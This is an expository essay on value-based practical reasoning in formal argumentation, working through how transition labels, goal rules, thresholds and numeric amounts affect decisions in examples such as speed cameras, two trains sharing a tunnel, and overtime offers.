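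A single sign per value therefore has to represent an overall judgement. If the modeller gives Ruth's journey a plus for friendship, Anna's claim disappears from the model. A minus removes the argument for going, and an equals sign removes both. In each case, the modeller has weighed Paul against Anna before any argument begins, and the label doesn't show how.

One way to handle the objection is to split the value. If friendship with Paul and friendship with Anna are separate values, the objection becomes an ordinary use of CQ9, and Ruth can settle it by ranking the two. This is reasonable when different people are affected, but less so when one person's happiness has two sources. *States, goals and values* instead uses priorities between the rules that produce the labels.

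A modeller could also label a transition as both promoting and demoting the same value. The Prolog program keeps promoted and demoted values in separate lists and lets a value appear in both, though none of the six road safety transitions has such a value. The query would then return the argument, and a second query would return the objection. But both would rest on friendship, so ranking the values could not settle the conflict, as with Dick's fishing.

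### One model, two choices

The road safety model shows how the remaining arguments lead to a decision. Suppose the government accepts the labels and the description of the current state, and expects motorists to slow down and deaths to fall under either policy. A critic could use CQ17 to challenge that expectation. Under these assumptions, introducing cameras means j₂, education means j₄, and doing nothing means j₀. The labels on these three transitions give six arguments.

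| Argument | Conclusion | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Introduce cameras | + | Life |
| C2 | Introduce cameras | + | Compliance |
| C3 | Do not introduce cameras | – | Freedom |
| E1 | Educate motorists | + | Life |
| E2 | Educate motorists | + | Compliance |
| E3 | Do not educate motorists | – | Budget |

Two arguments attack each other if the government cannot act on both. C3 therefore conflicts with C1 and C2, and E3 conflicts with E1 and E2. CQ9 produces these objections. In the model the government can carry out only one policy, so C1 and C2 also conflict with E1 and E2. These attacks come from CQ7 when the two arguments share a value and from CQ11 when they do not. C3 and E3 are compatible because the government can satisfy both by doing nothing.

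As in Bench-Capon's framework, an attack succeeds unless the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack. One government might rank freedom highest, followed by life, compliance and budget. C3 then defeats both arguments for cameras, C1 and C2, and neither can defeat it. E3 rests on the lowest value, so it defeats nothing. With C1 and C2 defeated, E1 and E2 stand, and the government educates its motorists.

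A second government has the same ranking but with freedom and budget swapped: budget, life, compliance, freedom. E3 now defeats both arguments for education, and C3 cannot defeat C1 or C2, so this government introduces cameras.

Both governments care more about saving lives than about making people obey the law, and each can admit that its policy has a drawback. The first still has to pay for education, and the second still intrudes on people's privacy.

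If a government ranks both freedom and budget above life, C3 and E3 are both undefeated, so it does nothing. It chooses this by elimination, because j₀ has no plus label from which to build an argument.

The method is less helpful to a government that ranks life first, followed by compliance, freedom and budget. C1 and E1 both appeal to the value of life, so each defeats the other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that the framework guarantees a single answer only if no arguments with the same value attack each other in a cycle, as C1 and E1 do. Two sets of arguments are therefore equally acceptable: C1, C2 and E3, which favour cameras, and E1, E2 and C3, which favour education.

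The framework does not break the tie, because C3 and E3 do not attack each other and so it never compares freedom with budget. The two policies have the same advantages, but cameras reduce freedom while education costs money, and this government would rather lose money. A modeller who wants that preference to lead the government to choose education has to add a rule for comparing what the options demote.

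## Rules that explain why a value is promoted

Mary and Jane cannot justify their labels to each other because, as *States, goals and values* points out, nothing in the 2007 model connects a label to what changes between the two states. *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, by Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, had already made a similar criticism in 2010 and noted how fast the table of labels grows as a modeller adds states.

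Goals in the 2007 model do not supply the missing reason, because the model treats a goal as a fixed set of atomic propositions. An agent can therefore satisfy a goal in only one way, and anyone who knows the state knows whether the goal has been met. Suppose Ruth wants to part from Paul on good terms. She might do this by seeing him or by telephoning to apologise, and Colin might doubt that a telephone call is enough. The 2007 model cannot represent these alternatives or Colin's doubt.

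*States, goals and values* remedies this by adding two sets of rules. Θ (theta) defines goals in terms of the atomic propositions. Δ (capital delta) replaces the valuation function δ and derives each label from the goals that hold before and after the transition.

### Defining a goal

Each clause in Θ has the form *head* ← *body*, which means that the head is true if the body is. The head is a newly defined term. The body is a conjunction of atomic propositions, other defined terms, or negations of either. With two more propositions in her model, Ruth could define parting on good terms like this:

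- *parted* ← *farewell*
- *parted* ← *phoned* ∧ *apologised*

Two clauses with the same head give two ways to satisfy the goal. If Colin disagrees about the telephone call, he can reject the clause that mentions it.

The clauses in Θ and the facts π(q) together form a logic program for the state q, and a goal is a query to that program. If the program can derive the goal, the goal holds in q. Otherwise it does not hold, because the program treats anything it cannot derive as false. A definition may also turn out to be one that no state satisfies. The article's example is a regular quadrilateral whose edge is everywhere the same distance from its centre, which sounds reasonable until one tries to draw a square circle. (The article assigns this objection to CQ16, but it belongs to CQ15, which asks whether anyone can achieve the goal.)

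An agent may want to bring something about, end it, keep it or prevent it. The article therefore classifies goals by comparing the current state with the next one.

| Type of goal | Holds now? | Holds next? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | No | Yes | Saying goodbye to a friend |
| Remedy | Yes | No | Ending a thirst |
| Maintenance | Yes | Yes | Staying alive |
| Avoidance | No | No | Not having a crash |

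These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because an agent wants only a few of the many things that are false now and could become true. The article links goals to values instead of giving each agent a list of goals, because a list wouldn't explain why the agent wants them. The modeller would also have to keep changing the list. Someone who wants to visit New Orleans may not want to live there, so the modeller would have to remove the goal after the visit and restore it whenever the person wanted to go again.

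### Deriving the label

A clause in Δ has this form, where *now* and *next* are the states at the start and end of the transition:

affects(*value*, *now*, *next*, *sign*) ← holds(*goal*, *now*, *true or false*) ∧ holds(*goal*, *next*, *true or false*)

The sign is a plus or a minus. The last clause in Δ has no conditions and makes the transition neutral:

affects(*value*, *now*, *next*, =)

Two clauses and this default are enough to reproduce Ruth's table of labels (t and f stand for true and false):

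- affects(friendship, *now*, *next*, +) ← holds(*farewell*, *now*, f) ∧ holds(*farewell*, *next*, t)
- affects(wealth, *now*, *next*, –) ← holds(*fare*, *now*, t) ∧ holds(*fare*, *next*, f)

The friendship clause also identifies Ruth's goal. Since only *farewell* explains why friendship is promoted, the clause rules out the reading in which she catches the train so that Paul will leave London.

The default clause has to come last because it has no conditions and so applies to every transition, including those that already have a plus or a minus. It works as a default only if the program tries the clauses in order and stops at the first one that applies.

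Writing a rule also makes a modeller treat similar cases alike. Suppose a modeller wants Ruth to get a minus for friendship when she stays in Liverpool. The modeller could define *missed* as Paul having gone without a farewell, and write a rule that demotes friendship when *missed* becomes true. But *missed* also becomes true if Ruth takes the train and Paul leaves early, so she gets a minus for a journey that failed through no fault of hers. To avoid this, the modeller has to add the condition that she is not in London. The rule then shows that the minus is for not making the effort, which the minus alone did not show.

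Maintenance goals are harder to handle. In the insulin case, taking Carla's insulin got no sign for Hal's life. A maintenance rule would give it a plus:

affects(life, *now*, *next*, +) ← holds(*alive*, *now*, t) ∧ holds(*alive*, *next*, t)

Hal can now argue that taking the insulin promotes life. But the same rule gives a plus to every transition he survives, even when nothing threatened him. *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim, 2016) describes a maintenance goal more narrowly, as something desirable that would cease to hold unless the agent acted. This fits Hal's case better, but a clause in Δ cannot check it, because the clause compares the start and end states of one transition, and what would have happened if Hal had not acted is the end state of a different transition.

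### Two trains and a tunnel

The article tests the rules on an example that Wooldridge and van der Hoek used for the original AATS. Two trains, one eastbound (E) and one westbound (W), run on separate circular tracks that pass through the same narrow tunnel. Each train is away, waiting at the tunnel or in it, so there are nine states. Each train is an agent that can move or idle, and we can think of the agent as the train's driver. Moving takes a train from away to waiting, from waiting into the tunnel, and from the tunnel to away. If both trains are in the tunnel, they crash and neither can move again.

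Θ needs one definition, *crash* ← *in*_E ∧ *in*_W. The values are Safety and Progress, and the eastbound driver's rules are:

- affects(safety, *now*, *next*, –) ← holds(*crash*, *now*, f) ∧ holds(*crash*, *next*, t)
- affects(progress, *now*, *next*, +) ← holds(*away*_E, *now*, t) ∧ holds(*waiting*_E, *next*, t)
- affects(progress, *now*, *next*, +) ← holds(*waiting*_E, *now*, t) ∧ holds(*in*_E, *next*, t)
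- affects(progress, *now*, *next*, +) ← holds(*in*_E, *now*, t) ∧ holds(*away*_E, *next*, t)

The westbound driver has the same rules with W in place of E. For one driver, these four clauses and the default replace a table of 162 entries. The Progress clauses are looser than the official form, because they check one proposition before the move and a different one after it. A train that goes once round its track promotes Progress at every step, even though it ends where it began.

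The difficulty arises when both trains are waiting.

| E | W | Result | E's Progress | W's Progress | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idles | Idles | Both still waiting | = | = | = |
| Moves | Idles | E in the tunnel | + | = | = |
| Idles | Moves | W in the tunnel | = | + | = |
| Moves | Moves | Crash | + | + | – |

Suppose both drivers rank Safety above Progress. Each can argue for moving because it promotes Progress, but each also faces an objection based on CQ9, that moving will demote Safety if the other driver moves too. The objection defeats the argument, so both trains wait for ever, although either could safely go through alone.

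The journal version of *States, goals and values* also gives each driver an argument for idling to promote Safety. The clauses do not support this argument, since none of them gives Safety a plus. An avoidance rule would give Safety a plus when a driver idles, but it would do the same when a driver enters the tunnel while the other idles. The objection is enough to cause the deadlock without this argument.

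Now suppose that the eastbound driver changes his mind about what counts as progress. Θ gains a definition, *safeToEnter* ← *waiting*_E ∧ *away*_W, and his rule for entering the tunnel becomes:

affects(progress, *now*, *next*, +) ← holds(*safeToEnter*, *now*, t) ∧ holds(*in*_E, *next*, t)

He now has an argument for entering only when W is away. The Safety objection does not apply, because W cannot reach the tunnel in one move when away.

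This change does not end the deadlock by itself. While both trains are waiting, the eastbound driver has no argument for moving, and the westbound driver still faces the old objection. That objection holds only if the westbound driver ranks Safety above Progress, he believes that both trains are waiting, and the eastbound driver enters at the same time. If the westbound driver knows the new rule, he can reply that the other driver has no reason to enter until W is away. He goes through, and the eastbound train follows.

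The solution works only if the drivers differ, because if both adopted the cautious rule, each would need the other to be away and neither would have an argument for moving. The solution also assumes that a driver with no argument for moving will stay where he is. Signals would also solve the problem, as would a social convention of the kind Wooldridge and van der Hoek studied.

Both drivers keep the same ranking of values, so the example shows that a difference in labelling can change what agents do. But the new rule puts into the meaning of progress some of the concern for safety that the ranking was supposed to express. The eastbound train gets just as far round its track by entering while W idles, yet the rule gives this no plus.

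### Mary and Jane give their reasons

If every agent uses the same Δ, the labels are the same for everyone. *States, goals and values* also allows an agent to have a personal program, Δ_ag, which is a subset of the full Δ. The agent may recognise only some of the values and keep only their clauses, or it may accept or reject individual clauses based on its own view of what promotes a value. The paper predicts that Δ will vary between agents in almost every application, since judgements about values are partly subjective. Agents could also have their own versions of Θ and dispute whether a goal had been reached, but the paper does not develop this.

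Mary and Jane use the same states and the same definitions:

- *successful* ← *rich* ∧ *famous*
- *separated* ← *I am in Australia* ∧ *my partner is in the UK*
- *separated* ← *I am in the UK* ∧ *my partner is in Australia*

(The online text of the journal version prints the opposite definition of *separated*, which would apply to couples living in the same country.)

Jane has one rule for Happiness:

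affects(happiness, *now*, *next*, +) ← holds(*successful*, *now*, *either*) ∧ holds(*successful*, *next*, t)

It does not matter whether she is successful already. If she is not, success is an achievement goal, and if she is, it is a maintenance goal. Mary has two rules:

- affects(happiness, *now*, *next*, –) ← holds(*hasPartner*, *now*, t) ∧ holds(*separated*, *next*, t)
- affects(happiness, *now*, *next*, +) ← holds(*hasPartner*, *now*, t) ∧ holds(*separated*, *next*, f)

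Both women also value Money, which being rich promotes, and Relationship, which depends on having a partner. Neither would lose her partner by moving, so Relationship is neutral. Applying the rules gives these labels:

| Choice | Money | Relationship | Happiness (Jane) | Happiness (Mary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | + | = | + | – |
| Stay | = | = | = | + |

Jane has two arguments for going and none against, so she goes. Mary stays if she ranks Happiness above Money. They might both rank Relationship highest and still choose differently, because Jane expects to cope with a long-distance relationship and Mary does not.

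When Mary uses CQ4 to deny that the move would promote Jane's happiness, she can now point to a rule and ask whether Jane will be happy so far from her partner. Jane can ask whether Mary will be unhappy if she gives up the prospect of success. Many arguments about public values have this form. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of people who all value fairness but disagree about whether equality of outcome or equality of opportunity promotes it.

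The rules also show what would change an agent's mind. If Mary's partner moved to Australia with her, *separated* would be false and her own rule would give the move a plus for Happiness. Someone who proposes this is using CQ6, the question of whether there is another way to achieve the same goal. *States, goals and values* requires the alternative to reach the goal and to promote some value under the agent's own rules.

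### When the rules conflict

Suppose Mary and Jane convince each other that both success and separation matter. Each then uses the combined program Δ_Jane ∪ Δ_Mary. Jane's rule gives the move a plus for Happiness and one of Mary's gives it a minus, so the program no longer returns a single sign. Restoring one requires a priority between the clauses, and they may still choose different priorities. The article presents this as a way to handle CQ8, the objection that an action harms the value it is meant to serve, without putting two signs on one transition.

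A priority between the clauses determines the sign of the move, but it may not determine what Jane should do. Suppose Jane puts her success rule first, so the move gets a plus for Happiness. Mary's other rule still gives staying a plus for the same value. If Jane ranks Happiness above Money, the two Happiness arguments defeat each other, and the value-based framework accepts either choice. Jane was sure she should go before she adopted Mary's rules. She is now undecided, even though she gives those rules lower priority.

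The article suggests that loss aversion could provide a general rule for setting priorities. Loss aversion, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described, is the tendency to care more about avoiding a loss than making a gain. A loss-averse agent prefers maintenance and avoidance goals to achievement and remedy goals. Mary's wish to avoid separation then takes priority over the wish to achieve success. The move gets a minus for Happiness, and staying keeps its plus.

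There are two ways to apply loss aversion, and they can lead to different choices. Suppose a loss-averse Mary ranks Money above Happiness. If loss aversion only settles conflicts between clauses for the same value, the move promotes Money and demotes Happiness, so her ranking decides and she goes. The article also considers comparing actions by the type of goal first and using the ranking of values only to break ties. Mary then stays, because the loss of Happiness outweighs the gain in Money. Her ranking would matter only if both values were under threat.

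But whether something counts as a loss depends on how the modeller describes it. Jane's question to Mary was about giving up the *prospect* of success, which Mary has now and will lose if she stays. A modeller could define *prospect* as true while the offer is open or once she is successful. Taking the job then maintains something Mary already has, so both sides can appeal to a loss, and loss aversion no longer decides between them. Kahneman and Tversky's work also helps to explain why people choose differently when the same options are described differently. A model that uses loss aversion to set priorities can be affected in the same way.

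### Where the reasons stop

Van der Weide and colleagues proposed a different way to explain a label. They represent a value as a *perspective*, which orders outcomes from worse to better. A transition promotes the value if it leads to an outcome that ranks higher from that perspective. They break each perspective down into more specific ones until each depends on one measurable attribute. In their example, two people are choosing a house, and one takes fun to mean living centrally, which depends on the neighbourhood, while the other takes it to mean being close to nature. Each can challenge the other's breakdown, for instance by objecting that a central neighbourhood is noisy.

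Like scoring each state, Van der Weide and colleagues' method keeps the labels for a value consistent, but it cannot represent a train as making progress all the way round a circular track if an outcome is just a state. They allow an outcome to include the history of earlier states, which would solve this problem but greatly increase the number of outcomes to rank. The rules in Δ can describe the train's progress directly, but they do no more than δ to prevent inconsistent labels.

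The rules also do not mention the action. *Taking the Long View*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, refers readers to *States, goals and values* for how to determine the labels of both δ and ε, but a clause in Δ contains only a value, two states and the goals that hold in them. Such a clause can explain why having fish is good, but not why Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not.

Atkinson and colleagues later renamed Θ and Δ as GProg and VProg and added a third program, CProg, which works out the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. With all three, Jane can explain why taking the job will make her rich and famous, why that counts as success, and why success will make her happy. They described this system as only semi-formal and planned to express it in ASPIC+, a general framework for structured arguments, so they could prove that its conclusions were consistent.

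Jane's explanation ends with her rule for Happiness. If Mary asks why success should make anyone happy, Jane has no further clause to offer. *States, goals and values* says that agents could also justify their values and their preferences between them, but it leaves out the additional machinery this would need. "Something must be taken as given," the paper says, and it prefers to start from values rather than desires. In the widely used belief-desire-intention model, a designer gives the agent a set of desires, and the agent commits itself to some of them. In the paper's model, the agent derives what it wants from its values and its current situation, so it can give a better reason than "I want it because I want it."

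Someone still has to write the rules used to derive a person's wants. Jane's rule was written to fit a woman already described as craving success. To write one for a real person, a modeller would need evidence about what makes that person happy, which neither Θ nor Δ provides.

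## Amounts and thresholds that signs leave out

Ruth's journey gets a minus for wealth whether the ticket costs £20 or £200. The sign gives the direction of a change but not its size, and the method for settling conflicts does not consider size either. An audience that ranks friendship above wealth sends Ruth to London at any fare she can afford. Most people are not like this. Ruth might pay £20 to see Paul off but decide to telephone him if the fare were £200. (In games, the same limitation hides the size of the payoffs.)

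A sign also leaves out whether the agent already had enough. Because δ depends on the start state, a modeller can label the same gain differently for a rich person and a poor one. But the table doesn't record how much is enough, or that the labels differ because one person already had enough.

### Numbers in place of signs

Atkinson and Bench-Capon mentioned in 2014 that δ and ε could return numbers to represent degrees of promotion and demotion, but did not develop the idea. The functions would be easy to change. The signature of δ would become Q × Q × V → ℝ, and PRAS would require a positive number instead of a plus.

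Numbers would help most when two arguments share a value. The government that ranked life first could not choose between speed cameras and education, because both promote life. If the labels gave the number of deaths each policy prevents, the government could choose the one that prevents more. Dick dislikes fishing but likes eating fish, so ε might return –2 for his pleasure and δ +3. If both functions measure pleasure in the same unit, the modeller could add these numbers and conclude that Dick should fish.

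Conflicts between different values are harder. Suppose that seeing Paul scores 5 for friendship and the fare scores –60 for wealth. Ruth's ranking of the two values uses neither number, so the modeller would also have to say how much wealth a unit of friendship is worth. With a rate for every pair of values, the modeller could add up all the effects of an action, giving the model something very like a utility function. Atkinson and Bench-Capon have related expected utility to value-based argument elsewhere, but *States, goals and values* objects that utility-based theories often take the utility function as given and not open to challenge. A critic could still use CQ4 to dispute the 5, but Ruth would probably find a 5 harder to defend than a plus sign.

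### Enough money and enough free time

The same article deals with having enough, while keeping the three signs. In its example, a worker must choose between money and leisure. The worker does eight hours a day at 10 an hour, so income is 80 and free time is 16 hours. The employer offers a ninth hour, which would raise income to 90 and reduce free time to 15 hours.

A *maximiser* always prefers more of a value. A *satisficer* has a threshold, T, beyond which more of the value makes no difference. The article describes satisficing as an extreme case of diminishing returns, the tendency for each additional amount of a good to be worth less than the one before. The rules for Δ compare the amount before the transition, *x*, with the amount after it, *y*.

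| Label | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| + | *y* > *x* | *y* > *x* and *x* < T |
| – | *y* < *x* | *y* < *x* and *y* < T |

Money is measured by income, which Θ defines as hours worked times the hourly rate, and leisure by free time. A satisficer who already has too little still gets a minus for losing more.

Suppose the money threshold is 80 and the leisure threshold is 15. For a worker who maximises both values, the ninth hour promotes money and demotes leisure, so the choice depends on how the worker ranks them. For a worker who satisfices on both, the ninth hour affects neither value, because 80 was already enough money and 15 hours will still be enough leisure. This worker has no argument for accepting the ninth hour, and so keeps the same hours. If the leisure threshold were 16, the ninth hour would demote leisure, and the worker would also have an argument against it.

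A worker can either maximise or satisfice each value, and can rank either value first, which makes eight types of worker. The article assumes that no worker will drop below a threshold they currently meet to gain more of the other value, even if they rank the other value higher. The table gives the article's results for workers who start with enough of both values. The columns headed "pay cut" cover the case where the employer reduces the hourly rate so far that even nine hours' pay is below the money threshold.

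| Money | Leisure | Ranked first | Enough leisure after nine hours | Same, with pay cut | Too little leisure after nine hours | Same, with pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | Maximise | Money | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Maximise | Maximise | Leisure | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Satisfice | Satisfice | Money | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Satisfice | Satisfice | Leisure | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
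| Maximise | Satisfice | Money | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Maximise | Satisfice | Leisure | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Satisfice | Maximise | Money | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Satisfice | Maximise | Leisure | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

At the usual rate, the ranking of the values affects the choices only of workers who maximise both. The other six act on their thresholds, so workers with the same ranking can choose differently.

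The pay cut makes more workers accept the overtime. If nine hours would still leave enough leisure, the number who accept rises from three of the eight types to seven. If nine hours would leave too little, it rises from one to three. The cut leaves the money satisficers with less money than they need, so they have a reason to work longer. A pay rise can have the opposite effect. At a rate of 12, seven hours bring in 84, so a leisure maximiser who needs only 80 can go home an hour earlier. The article suggests that this is probably why employers often pay a higher rate only for the overtime hours.

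The article compares this to a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. In the economist Alfred Marshall's example, poor families eat bread and a little ham. When bread becomes more expensive, they can no longer afford the ham, so they buy more bread to replace it.

The pay-cut results depend on whether the modeller treats the cut and the worker's response as one transition or two, because signs do not record amounts. Suppose the employer cuts the rate to 8 and offers the ninth hour at the same time. A worker who accepts goes from 80 to 72, and one who refuses goes from 80 to 64. Both transitions demote money for maximisers and satisficers alike, so the labels do not show that accepting loses less money. To get a plus for accepting, the modeller has to make the cut a separate, earlier transition, so that the worker then chooses between staying at 64 and moving up to 72.

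But if the cut comes first, it should not matter whether the worker's pay has just fallen or was always too low, yet it does in the fuller table in the workshop version of *States, goals and values*. There, a worker who satisfices both values and ranks money first refuses to give up sufficient leisure if pay was always too low, but accepts after a cut. People may well resent a cut more than a low wage, but none of the rules reflects this. According to the text, everyone who ranks money first will also accept after the cut, even if it leaves them too little leisure, but in the table the worker who maximises money and satisfices leisure refuses.

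Workers may also refuse the ninth hour for different reasons. Chris Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* contrasts Suzy and Mary, who both turn down a better option. Suzy does so because what is good enough gives her what she wants. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but she would have to give up something else she cares about. The worker who satisfices on both values resembles Suzy, and the one who maximises both but ranks leisure first resembles Mary. An employer could tell them apart by offering a bonus for no extra work, which only the second would have a reason to take.

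### One beer and eight

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, object that AATS+V treats promoting a value as a reason to act even when the agent already has enough of it. They point out that one beer can promote happiness but eight will not, because of the hangover. They acknowledge the rules for maximisers and satisficers, but consider these rules very complex and doubt that they provide a workable way to say that a value need not increase further.

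The first part of the objection is too strong. δ can assign a plus to the move from no beers to one and a minus to the move from seven to eight, since these are different pairs of states, but it cannot explain why the signs differ.

In the beer example, if two beers were enough, the satisficer rules would make the eighth neutral, so the drinker would have no reason either to drink it or to refuse it. To give the eighth beer a minus, the modeller needs either a rule under which happiness falls as the number of beers rises above some limit, or a second value, such as health.

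The satisficer rules are less complex than they look. They give the same labels as the maximiser rules would if the modeller counted any amount above the threshold as equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 80, incomes of 80, 90 and 100 all count as 80, so moving between them is neutral, while a rise from 70 to 90 counts as a rise from 70 to 80 and gets a plus. Complexity is a fairer criticism of how the article combines the labels. The eight types of worker depend on a ranking of values, an assumption about keeping thresholds and a preference for satisficing over maximising. The disagreements over the pay cut show how hard it is to apply all of these consistently.

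### Filtering propositions instead of labelling moves

Wyner and colleagues propose a different method, which they call value-based formal reasoning (VFR). It attaches values to propositions rather than to transitions. Each agent has a *value profile*, which gives every value a weight. The agent also gives each proposition a weight for each value. A proposition is acceptable if, for every value, its weight is at least as high as the weight in the profile. In symbols, if *w*(*v*) is the profile's weight for the value *v*, and *s*(*p*, *v*) is the weight of the proposition *p* for that value, the acceptable propositions are:

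{ *p* : there is no value *v* for which *s*(*p*, *v*) < *w*(*v*) }

The weights come from a finite ordered scale. An agent who sees no connection between a proposition and a value can enter a question mark, which never counts against the proposition.

In the informal example, someone who gives taste a low weight will drink good or bad coffee, but someone who gives it a high weight will drink only good coffee. The worked example has two values, P and Q, and four propositions. The agent's profile gives P a weight of 2 and Q a weight of 1.

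| Proposition | Weight for P (needs 2) | Weight for Q (needs 1) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ | 1 | 2 | No |
| *p*₂ | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| *p*₃ | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| *p*₄ | 3 | 1 | Yes |

(The accompanying text says that the agent has the higher requirement for Q, but the numbers and the authors' Prolog program both give it to P.)

*p*₁ fails only because it falls short on P. It has more than it needs for Q, but a surplus on one value cannot make up for a shortfall on another. The agent therefore doesn't need an exchange rate between values or a ranking of them.

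Wyner and colleagues apply the filter to actions using STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. A STRIPS action lists which propositions must be true beforehand, which must be false, which the action makes true and which it makes false. Everything else stays as it was. In the value-based version, an agent may perform an action only if every proposition the action makes true is acceptable.

Suppose that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are true at the start and that the agent's goal is *p*₄. The example has these actions:

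| Action | Must be true | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | *p*₁, *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₁ |
| O2 | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | None |
| O3 | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | None |
| O3′ | *p*₃ | *p*₁, *p*₄ | None |

The agent may not use O3′, because it makes *p*₁ true. The agent can reach *p*₄ by performing O1 and then O3, which leaves *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ true. It can also perform O2 and then O3, but *p*₁ then remains true as well. The filter allows this because neither action made *p*₁ true.

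Wyner and colleagues therefore add a stricter definition, which requires an action to remove any unacceptable proposition among its own preconditions. O1 does this. O2 also satisfies the definition, but only because *p*₁ is not one of its preconditions. If O2 listed *p*₁ as a precondition, it would still lead from the same starting state to the same result, but the agent could not use it. So whether the agent may leave *p*₁ in place depends partly on how the modeller writes the action. Wyner and colleagues accept that the definition may remove only some of what the agent finds unacceptable, and leave alternatives to future work.

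The method can allow the agent to drink one beer but not eight. A modeller could give happiness a weight of 2 in the profile, and give "has drunk one beer" a weight of 2 and "has drunk eight beers" a weight of 0. However, the method gives the agent no reason to drink the first beer, since doing nothing is also acceptable, whereas PRAS provides an argument for drinking it. Wyner and colleagues describe the method as a constraint on the available actions and do not provide a way to choose among those that pass.

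The filter also checks each proposition separately. If "has drunk two beers" and "is driving" are each acceptable, the agent is allowed to make both true. To forbid the combination, the modeller would have to treat it as a proposition of its own.

The weight in the profile also has two uses. Wyner and colleagues describe it as the importance of the value to the agent, but the filter uses it as a minimum standard. A value can be very important without having a high minimum. A person may care more about having air to breathe than about anything else and still be content with an ordinary supply. In the working-hours example, the thresholds are separate from the ranking, so a worker can rank money first and need very little of it.

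Wyner and colleagues present their system as a form of satisficing consequentialism, which judges actions by their results and permits any action whose result is good enough. This is a response to critics who say that consequentialism demands too much by always requiring the best result. The system evaluates an action by what is true afterwards, so what the agent gives up matters only if it leaves an unacceptable proposition true. If having $100 is acceptable, an agent with $150 may throw away $50.

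### When signs can come from amounts

The rules for money compare the amount before a transition with the amount after it, and a modeller might hope to treat every value this way. *Practical Reasoning Using Values* (van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, 2009) takes a similar approach by defining values as preferences. Comparing amounts can work for a particular value only if its labels let us give each state an amount that rises across every transition labelled plus, falls across every transition labelled minus and stays the same across every transition labelled equals.

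Suppose that such amounts exist, and write *f*(*q*) for the amount in state *q*. Consider a cycle, which is a series of transitions that ends where it began: q₁ to q₂, q₂ to q₃, and so on up to qₖ and back to q₁. The changes along the way must add up to zero:

[*f*(q₂) – *f*(q₁)] + [*f*(q₃) – *f*(q₂)] + … + [*f*(q₁) – *f*(qₖ)] = 0

If one of these changes is above zero, another must be below it, and vice versa. A cycle of transitions therefore contains both a promotion and a demotion, or neither.

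The eastbound train fails this test. While the other train stays away from the tunnel, the eastbound train can go from away to waiting, into the tunnel, and back to away, and every move promotes Progress. The amount of Progress would have to rise with each move, but the last move restores the original state, so that state would need a higher amount than itself, which is impossible.

A cycle can be a single transition from a state to itself. When the man on the platform reads his novel and no train comes, his state does not change, but the transition is labelled with a plus for enjoyment. No amount in the state can explain that label either. Money passes the test, and so does money with a threshold, because capped income is also an amount. Happiness that rises with the first beers and falls with later ones passes too, so the beer objection is not a reason to abandon amounts.

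Passing the test does not guarantee that suitable amounts exist. Suppose the moves from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* promote a value, the direct move from *a* to *c* demotes it, and no move leads back to *a*. There is no cycle, but *c* would need both a higher amount than *a* and a lower one. To catch such cases, we have to include cycles that follow some transitions backwards, reversing the signs of those transitions. Going from *a* to *b* to *c* and then backwards to *a* now gives three promotions and no demotion.

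With this change, the condition is also sufficient. To see why, we can put states linked by an equals sign on the same level, and draw an arrow from the lower level to the higher for each plus or minus. The condition ensures that no path of arrows returns to its starting point, so we can assign 0 to the levels with no arrow into them, and assign every other level one more than the highest number among the levels with arrows into it. These numbers reproduce all the signs, but they need not be the real amounts. Incomes of 70, 80, 90 and 100 produce the same signs as 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a modeller cannot tell from the signs how much a worker gained.

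A model that judges only states is too weak for some values. In VFR, judging all three of the train's positions acceptable would leave the driver free to idle for ever. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) notes that earlier work by Luo and others interpreted a value as a formula that is true or false in each state. If a value counts as promoted when its formula becomes true, the amount has only two levels, and no series of moves can promote the value twice without demoting it in between. A worker who went from eight hours to nine and then to ten could not promote money both times. The 2022 paper instead takes values as primitive and attaches the labels to transitions, so a value can be promoted at every step of a loop.

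A modeller who wants to record amounts could add the distance travelled to the train's state. The train would then never return to the same state, and Progress could rise with every move. But an AATS has a finite set of states, so the modeller would have to choose a maximum distance, beyond which the train could make no further progress.

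## Effects beyond the next state

A label, whether a sign or an amount, describes a single transition. Many sensible actions promote nothing immediately but make a later promotion possible. Buying a theatre ticket, for example, costs money now and provides entertainment only on the evening of the play. PRAS uses only the labels on transitions that leave the current state, so it produces an argument against buying the ticket and none in favour. It also produces no argument against actions that do no immediate harm but make later harm possible.

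### A chess move that seems pointless

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the problem in *Taking the Long View* with a chess position. A player can force a draw immediately by repeating moves. He can also try a safe move, which gives him a simple win if his opponent makes a mistake and still allows the draw if his opponent replies correctly. Or he can make an adventurous move that unbalances the position, so that whoever plays better will win.

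| Event | Leads to | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Player repeats moves | Draw | Time + |
| Player makes the safe move | Position where a draw is available | Time – |
| Player makes the adventurous move | Unbalanced position | Excitement +, Time – |
| After the safe move, opponent replies correctly | Draw still available | None |
| After the safe move, opponent makes a mistake | Win | Satisfaction + |
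| After the adventurous move, player outplays opponent | Win | Satisfaction + |
| After the adventurous move, opponent outplays player | Loss | Satisfaction –, Regret – |

(The minus for regret means that the player suffers regret, so the value is really the avoidance of regret.)

A player who looks only one step ahead sees the first three rows. Repeating saves time, and the adventurous move is exciting but slow. The safe move wastes time and offers nothing in return, so no ranking of the values would lead him to choose it. If he looks two steps ahead, he sees that the safe move might win and cannot lose, so he has a reason to play it if he cares more about satisfaction than time.

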